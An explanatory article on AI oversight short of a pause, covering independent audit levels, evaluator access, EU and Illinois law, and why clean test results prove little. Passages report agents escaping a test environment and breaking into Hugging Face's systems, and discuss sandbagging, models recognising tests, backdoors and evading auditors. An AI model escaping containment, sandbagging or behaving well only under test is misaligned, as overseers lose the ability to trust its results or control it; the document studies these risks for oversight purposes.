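# AI oversight short of a pause: independent audit, regulatory sandboxes and monitored deployment

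## What lies between open access and a moratorium?

AI oversight means checking artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them, and restricting or stopping systems that do harm. Companies, governments and outside experts share this work, but they disagree about how much of it should happen before people start to use a system. The options range from open access to a pause. Under open access, a company releases a system to anyone, without vetting users and without conditions from an outside body. A pause is a halt to the training or release of some class of AI systems, by one company or by many. A moratorium is a pause that a law or an agreement imposes. Some developers paused parts of their own training in 2026.

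Existing law still applies to a system under open access. An employer may not discriminate, for example, whatever software it uses to sort job applications. But the European Commission considers existing rules insufficient for AI. People often cannot find out why a system made a particular decision, so it may be difficult to tell whether a rejected applicant was treated unfairly.

The tools between open access and a moratorium let development and use continue under conditions. In an independent audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. When a company has its annual accounts audited, for example, an accountant from another firm examines the invoices and bank records, and investors who never see those records rely on the signed opinion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for something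 similar for frontier developers, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that AI currently gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than financial statements, consumer products or food supply chains. An audit is broader than an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Auditors may use evaluations as evidence, along with company records and staff interviews.

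A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a public authority supervises the development or testing of an innovative system on terms both sides have agreed. It is much like a driving lesson, in which the learner drives in real traffic, but only for an hour and with an instructor who explains the rules and has a second brake pedal.

Monitored deployment is real use of a system with limits on who may use it or for what, continuing observation, and a means of restricting or withdrawing it. Medicine has long worked this way. A regulator may allow only specialists to prescribe a new drug, doctors report the side effects they see, and the maker can take the drug off the market. Patients rely on the drug as a finished product, and the observation has no set end date.

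### Four questions to ask of any tool

Four facts describe any oversight tool well enough to compare it with another: who examines, what they examine, at which stage, and who can stop the system.

The people checking an AI system may be the company's own staff, an auditor, a public official or a nurse who uses it. They know different things and have different reasons to keep quiet about problems. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries.

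Auditors may examine a single model, the product around it or the whole company. A narrow audit can create a false sense of safety. A model might pass every test and still do damage because thieves copied it from a badly guarded server, a security weakness that testing the model's answers would not reveal. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company's hardware and decision-making as well as its software.

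Oversight can take place during training, before release, or during use. Developers use their own models internally, often before any customer does, so a model can cause harm before a check at release, or without ever being released. Even an accurate audit finding at release can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, and users change their habits.

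The tools differ most in their power to stop a system. An auditor can write a damning report, but an audit as defined includes no power to halt anything, so that decision falls to the company, its customers or a regulator. A legal power to stop a system may also be useless in practice, because a provider can switch off a model it runs on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies of one it has published for download. Among the possible steps, EU law distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching further customers, from recall, which means getting it back from the organisations that already have it or disabling it there.

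### Providers and deployers

Stopping a system becomes harder when several organisations each control a part of it. Suppose a company trains a large language model, software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. A start-up uses the model to build a product that reads the notes on arriving emergency patients and puts the urgent cases first. A hospital buys the product for its nurses.

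*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. So the model company is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the triage product, and the hospital is the deployer. The start-up is also a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into its own system. A hospital that wrote its own triage software and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

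Each of the three sees something the others miss. The model company knows how it trained the model but never sees the ward. The start-up knows its own product but relies on the model company to learn about the model's weaknesses. Only the hospital sees nurses repeatedly overrule the ranking during a night shift. EU law gives the hospital duties that match its position. The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises them: the hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months and report risks. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the hospital must also suspend use if a risk appears.

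These roles can change without anybody building anything new. The European Commission's *Article 25* text, which includes amendments of July 2026, makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system if the deployer puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the start-up had sold only a tool for summarising notes, and the hospital began using it to rank emergency patients. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would take on a provider's duties. The start-up would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

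But the start-up owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. One line in the product terms can therefore leave a hospital with a provider's duties but without the start-up's knowledge of the system.

### Two things called a sandbox

European regulators use "sandbox" to mean a supervised project with a plan and an end date. The amended *Article 57* of the AI Act, which governs these projects, allows testing in real-world conditions inside a sandbox, so the legal term does not imply isolation as it does in programming, where a sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep software from reaching anything outside it.

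A technical sandbox limits what software can access, while a regulatory sandbox sets out who supervises the work and on what terms. A project may have both or neither, and confusing them can mislead people in either direction. A patient who hears that a triage tool is "in a sandbox" may assume that it cannot affect her care, when the agreed plan may allow a trial on patients like her. A company that reports having tested a model "in a sandbox" may mean a sealed-off server, with no official present, no agreed plan and no report from an authority at the end.

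*Testbed Europe* (2026), an article on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, notes that regulatory sandboxes are voluntary for providers and open to systems outside the high-risk class. It adds that calling a product a "beta" creates no general exemption, because a company can legally put a system on the market or into service even when it charges nothing or is the only user.

### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

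The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Most of the Act sorts systems by what people use them for. General-purpose models have no single use, so they have separate rules. The table is based on the European Commission's overview.

| Class | Examples | Consequence | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases | Ban | February 2025 for eight practices; December 2026 for a ninth, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
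| High-risk, sensitive uses | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | Duties before sale and during use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, AI in regulated products | Systems in lifts or toys | Duties before sale and during use | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Models that can perform a wide range of tasks | Transparency and copyright duties; risk assessment and mitigation for models that may pose systemic risks | August 2025 |

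Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, which include risk management, good data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Act also requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. It adds no rules for minimal-risk systems, which the Commission says make up the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU, so it leaves open access to most AI software unchanged.

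The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Parliament and the member states said they moved the dates because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for conformity assessment. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and guidance were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a European think tank on regulation. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will apply from then even if the standards are not ready.

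A transitional rule in the European Union's amending law matters nearly as much as the dates. The duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use a CV-sorting program that goes on sale in November 2027 for years without the high-risk duties applying. AI systems change often, as CERRE stresses, so much of the rule's effect will depend on which updates count as significant.

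### The timing problem

Exempting what is already installed is a concession to a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on the early life of a technology: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Nobody at the hospital knows on the first day whether the triage tool underrates some group of patients. Two years later the records might show that it does, but by then the hospital may have reorganised its emergency department around the tool and lost the staff who used to sort patients by hand.

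Chesterman (2023) argues that the question for an emerging technology is when to regulate it, not whether. Legislators also face what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which the structure of legal institutions makes them slower than technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

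Some people conclude that regulators should act early but lightly, and keep adjusting. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes flexible regulation as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma, the other being to try to predict a technology's possible futures. Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma insoluble, and he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. Audits, sandboxes and monitored deployment suit that approach because they can produce information about a system while it can still be changed. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall within existing jurisdictions. Many fields therefore already have an authority that could do the supervising.

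The same dilemma can push people towards a pause. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses an epidemic analogy to argue for strong early intervention. Closing a border works best before the virus has crossed it, when officials know least, and may no longer work by the time they know more. The paper claims only that AI could behave like an epidemic, where systems spread fast and one failure sets off others. Supporters of a pause need the stronger premise that some AI systems will. If they are right, the intermediate tools share a serious defect, because a trial in real use exposes people to the risk it is meant to study.

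So the disagreement is about what the first failures will look like. A patient ranked badly by a hospital's tool may die, but staff can notice the pattern and the hospital can turn the tool off that night. Learning from use makes sense in that case, but much less so for a model whose first serious failure might spread beyond anyone's control before a regulator had read the incident report. However, a pause prevents anyone from learning how a system behaves in use. Unless researchers can find out by other means, the regulator will know little more when the pause ends than when it began.

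## What does an independent audit examine, and how much can it prove?

An auditor can find risks in a system before the public is exposed to them. What the auditor learns depends on what the company lets them examine and for how long. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had no more access than an ordinary user.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

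Suppose the hospital with the triage product wants to know whether it can rely on the model underneath. In an evaluation, researchers might give the model 500 invented patient notes and report that it ranked 480 of them correctly. An auditor would then check whether the researchers ran the test as described, whether the company left out a worse run, and whether the hospital will get the same model the researchers tested.

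Certification goes further than an audit. A certifying body declares that a product or company meets a published standard, usually for a limited period. An audit can supply the evidence, but the certifier also needs a standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough. California has asked a group of experts to advise in November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

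Financial auditors also tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Reasonable assurance, the level given in an ordinary audit of annual accounts, means the auditor has tested enough records to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that the accounts give a fair picture. An accountant who gives limited assurance has done less, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts are wrong. The strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked. Even reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee that there was no fraud, though the public often thinks it does. Accountants call this misunderstanding the expectations gap, and Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditors could face it too.

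### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that anyone reading an audit report can tell how thorough the audit was. Auditors try to catch mistakes and carelessness at every level, and at the upper two they also try to catch a company that is lying to them.

| Level | Duration | Access to the AI systems | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
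|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial view of the internals; all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full view of all models, training data and computing records | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
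| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full view, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous skills, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and spend some time trying to break the safeguards. They read the documents the company gives them and ask key staff who reports to whom. This is enough to find capabilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between a policy and its supporting paperwork. But the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They will miss anything the company hides, as well as abilities that only skilled and patient prompting would reveal. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage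 and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit. They say one of the first examples came from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, which reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the danger that its models might sabotage the company's work.

An AAL-2 audit relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they get the same results. They compare release checklists and records of decisions with what staff in safety, security, policy and product teams say happened. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Auditors can thereby detect negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that the company wrote down but did not follow. However, they assume that the samples they saw are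 typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a problem in a part of the company they did not sample.

AAL-3 auditors have the authority to examine any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen. One of their main methods is compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. Training a large model takes so much computing power that a big undisclosed run should show up as unexplained machine time. The auditors should detect most concealment, but they could still miss it if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or if several parties colluded. A very suspicious outsider would therefore not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

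AAL-4 is for cases where each side expects the other to cheat, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several unconnected audit teams would work separately and inspect sites at short notice. They would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Auditors could then detect even fairly small secret training runs. They could still be defeated by an evasion method that nobody has thought of, or by an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

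Only the AAL-2 forecast in the table has reached its target date, and no published audit appears to claim that level. The nearest candidate may be METR's work inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and received data on training and computing power, along with results from unreleased models. The length and some of the access fit AAL-2, but METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, a much narrower question than whether the company's safety practices work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) dealt more directly with safety and covered four developers, but its assessment window was only a month. The forecast of AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks optimistic, since that level would require far more access than any developer is known to have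 given.

### Why audit the company and not just the model?

A narrow audit misleads people when they treat one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, as if it represented the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A developer runs many models, including preview versions for partners, versions adapted to one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. Auditors may establish that the public chatbot is well controlled without learning about an internal agent that can change the company's code. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

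Configuration drift occurs when the setup around a model changes but the model itself does not. Engineers may give the model access to a new tool, relax a filter or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Any of these can change what the system does, so an auditor who tested a trial copy with last month's settings may have learned little about the product on sale.

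A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model might refuse a direct request to write a malicious program, but could still write it in pieces inside software that splits the job into twenty harmless-looking requests. Judging a system by its parts can also make it seem more dangerous than it is, because strict outside controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

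The fourth case is the badly guarded server. Logins, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse protect only the company's public service. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without those protections. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Auditors who examine hardware and decision-making as well as software can also check one kind of evidence against another. Hardware records can reveal a model that nobody mentioned in an interview. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what they stood to lose if it delayed a release, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

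Developers' internal use of their models strengthens the case for examining the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can examine how the company monitors its own AI agents and what permissions those agents have. Evaluators cannot see this information if they can only send questions to the finished product.

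Audits may be able to go further still. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes AAL-2 and above as the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature, but notes that nobody had proposed auditing how well a company's staff understand their own systems. Such an audit could matter more as developers hand research work to AI.

A company-wide audit is hard to carry out, as Brundage and colleagues accept. A narrower audit can still be useful if the auditors state clearly what they left out. For example, a hospital might reasonably ask only about the version of the model in its triage product, but it should not treat a good result as an assessment of the developer as a whole.

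### How much access do evaluators need?

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they support. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies what developers give evaluators as access to the model, information about it, or time.

With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its replies. The developer may also show them the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or let them test a version that has not been trained to refuse requests. Evaluators can find dangerous abilities this way, but only if they think of the right requests, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

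With grey-box access, evaluators may see some of the model's internal data, such as log-probabilities (the likelihood the model assigned to each possible next word, on a logarithmic scale) or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network). They may also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples they choose, which can reveal abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. With white-box access, evaluators can view and change all of the activations, trace how each part of the network contributes to an output, and examine the safety filters separately. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed frontier model, so most of the evidence for its value comes from models that anyone can download.

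Evaluators can easily misread what they see if they lack information about the model. If a model fails to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction in the system prompt to refuse. An evaluator who has read the prompt can often tell which. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: the training data, the settings in real use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can share each in outline or in detail. For its own tests, it might say only that nothing contradicts the evaluator's findings, or it might provide the full transcripts.

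The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

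Charnock and colleagues combine the three headings into access levels AL1 to AL3, which are easy to confuse with the AALs. AL1 is black-box access with fairly basic information; AL2 adds grey-box access and more detailed information; and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. They think developers could provide AL2 now.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A version without refusal training would be as useful to a criminal as to a tester, and a list of weaknesses in the filters shows how to get past them. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, inviting evaluators to work on site, or giving them accounts that expire. All of this takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay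 a release.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that protects data even from the machine's owner, can solve part of the problem. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, the institute where Brundage works. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and the model's weights then entered an enclave at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. Keeping the questions secret matters because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. But the pilot used one small model and an existing set of safety questions, and AVERI published no safety score, so it provides little evidence about whether an enclave could support months of work inside a flagship model.

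Deeper access does not always buy a better answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. They set them three tasks:

- For 1,650 small classifiers, the auditor had to estimate how differently each treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than a deeper view.
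- In a second task, with 1,500 classifiers, a developer might pass off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Here a view of the internals was decisive.
- With four large language models, the auditor had to spot lies. Most of the benefit of access came from opening a single internal layer, and on kinds of lies that the auditor had not met in training, seeing more did not always help.

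Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another, so a company that will not give access to its model's internals might allow more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, saying that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes. Both may be right, depending on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor measuring an average difference between groups can make up for limited access with more data, but no practical number of ordinary questions will expose a backdoor whose trigger nobody guesses. The experiments also gave the auditing networks the right answers to learn from, which an auditor of a new frontier model seldom has.

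Outside investigators' access can be limited even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report.

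### What can a clean test result prove?

If evaluators send a model 3,000 requests and it handles every one safely, the result puts an upper limit on its likely failure rate but doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Call the chance of failure on any one request *p*. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the 95% upper bound, evaluators ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a 1-in-20 piece of luck:

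(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, the result is consistent with up to 1,000 failures a day. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 1,600 failures a day.

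The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But the test doesn't distinguish well between low rates. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, yet at a million uses a day it would fail about 100 times daily. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, evaluators would need about three million clean trials. That might be possible if a computer can grade the answers, but it is hardly practical if a doctor has to read each one.

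Deeper access can save evaluators a lot of work. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful reply, even one that would appear only once in a million attempts. The method works less well when a harmful reply could take thousands of forms, because the evaluator cannot list them all.

### Why real use is harder than the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is independent and that the trials resemble real use. Test questions usually meet neither assumption. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and then reword them. Suppose the 3,000 requests were 100 scenarios in 30 versions each, and the model always handled every version of a scenario in the same way. The evaluators would have run only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

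A larger sample does not help if it differs from real use in ways that matter. If evaluators test a triage tool on notes they wrote in tidy, full sentences, even a million of them would reveal very little about how the tool handles notes from tired nurses, who use abbreviations and leave out much of the patient's history. Users also change their habits, so test questions that matched real use in the spring may no longer match it by the autumn.

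The assumption does not hold for attackers, who search for the rare request that works rather than picking requests at random. Once they find it, they can reuse it and share it. A weakness that would turn up once in ten million ordinary requests can then cause harm every day. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack as well as in ordinary conditions.

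Auditors also need to know how bad a failure could be and whether many copies of the system would fail at once, which an average failure rate doesn't show. A thousand failures across a million separate chats may be tolerable if each produces one bad paragraph, but the number of failures is the wrong measure if one of them is an agent deleting a hospital's records.

### Models that recognise a test

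This section has so far assumed that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which may no longer be a safe assumption. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3,000 clean trials, only about 300 would show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, or 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If the model recognised every test, a clean result would set no upper bound on that rate.

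The 90% is only an illustration, and no one has a reliable figure, but there are signs that the problem is real. Charnock and colleagues note Apollo Research's concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests might partly have come from recognising them. By November 2026, Goyal and colleagues were describing models in general as becoming aware of evaluations, and gave this as a reason to study manipulated audit evidence.

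METR reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they must have known they were being scored. But a hacking exercise may be easy to recognise as a test, so the incident does not show that models can spot a well-disguised one. It also does not show that the agents behaved better because they were being tested, and if anything, the test gave them a reason to misbehave.

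Auditors can respond by making tests look more like ordinary traffic and by reading the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, although a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences it. Full transcripts of the company's own tests may help them distinguish good behaviour from memorised answers. If auditors can see the model's activations, they can also look for internal patterns associated with sandbagging, which Brundage and colleagues include in an AAL-2 audit. Most of these methods require the grey-box or white-box access that companies are most reluctant to give.

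### When a finding expires

Every figure so far applies to one version of a system. If the developer retrains the model the next day, the 3,000 clean trials were run on a model that customers no longer use, and strictly the count for the new model starts at zero. An auditor may argue that the change was too small to invalidate the old result, but would need separate evidence to show that.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company during the same period. A long audit may therefore describe in detail a model that already has a successor. Charnock and colleagues see the same risk in a 20-day evaluation, since the developer may alter the model before release. Audit methods can also go out of date. Krywko's *Can independent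 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* says that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Brundage and colleagues would set how often each check happens by how quickly its subject changes. A company's safety culture and decision rules change slowly, so auditors might examine them in depth once or twice a year. Software would continuously monitor the live system for changes in behaviour. Auditors would also carry out reviews triggered by specific events, such as a training run, a release or a serious incident.

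An audit report needs to list the conditions on which its conclusion depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and the route by which customers reach the system. Suppose the start-up with the triage product switches to a new version of the model. The certificate would lose its full status at once, and the auditors would repeat the tests that the change could affect. They would not need to interview the whole company again, because a new model version does not alter who approves releases. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

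It is hard to decide which changes should trigger a new review. If every adjustment to a filter did, the auditors would never finish, and a company might put off useful repairs to avoid a review. If only a new model did, a series of small adjustments could add up to a different product without another review. Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an accounting error must be before it matters, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Auditors also have to find out that a change has happened, and at the lower assurance levels they have limited means of noticing one the company doesn't report.

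To avoid relying entirely on triggers, GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators stay in the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They could then notice a change that nobody had listed as a trigger, although a developer could replace a model in the three months between reports.

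## What do laws and voluntary accords on audit require?

Developers gave most of the access described so far voluntarily, but Illinois will soon require the largest frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state with such a requirement, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but the promise is not legally binding. The EU requires an outside check of some AI systems but lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own.

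### Who must have an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to be audited. A frontier developer is a company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by training in two stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The start-up that sells the triage product earns far less, and the hospital trains no model, so neither needs an audit.

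The Act deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
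- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a triage model used at 200 hospitals underrates the urgency of heart attacks in women. It could cause many more than 50 deaths over a year and still fall outside the definition, because the patients die one at a time and the model has done nothing on the list. A hospital will therefore learn very little from an Illinois audit report about whether its triage tool works.

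### What the auditor checks, sees and publishes

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which is mainly about the frontier AI framework, a developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from its internal use of models. If a developer commits in its framework to testing for bioweapons knowledge before every release, for example, the auditor can ask for the results of each test.

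The company chooses its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The Illinois General Assembly also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unless someone writes detailed standards for frontier AI by 2028, the first auditors will have to borrow them from other fields or devise their own.

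The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything the company published with parts blacked out. But the company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, restricting note-taking and forbidding copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or direct tests of a model. An auditor could argue that these are sometimes necessary, but the wording fits a document review better. A document review might be enough to establish whether a committee met before a release, but it would be a poor basis for an AAL-2 audit, which needs interviews and repeated tests.

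In the report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied" with section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe and explain them, and recommend improvements where the auditor has any. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The report must name the people who took part, disclose conflicts of interest, and set out the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. The account of methods may be the most useful part for an outside reader, because the Act does not require the auditor to state an assurance level.

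Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

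State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact the version they see on the same grounds. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to have one occasionally. The Act does not specify how officials would get an unredacted report if the company objected.

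### Penalties and the power to stop a model

A large frontier developer that fails to get the required audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case for these violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the audit requirement to apply, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, though the damage to its reputation may be greater.

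Conduct described in a critical audit report may be a violation, but the report itself is not. If an auditor found that a company had released a model without running a test it promised in its framework, the Attorney General could sue over the missing test. The Illinois General Assembly did not give the auditor or the state the power to withdraw the model based on that finding.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

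### What starts in 2027 and what waits until 2028

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and any duty without its own date starts then. Only the framework and the audit have a 2028 date. Law firms' summaries of this timetable can seem contradictory because they emphasise different dates. Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises that most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, while Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) stresses that many substantive obligations begin in 2028.

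| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2027 |
| Regular summaries to the state of risk from internal use, every three months by default | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
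| Reporting of critical safety incidents; protection for whistleblowers | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publishing and following a framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
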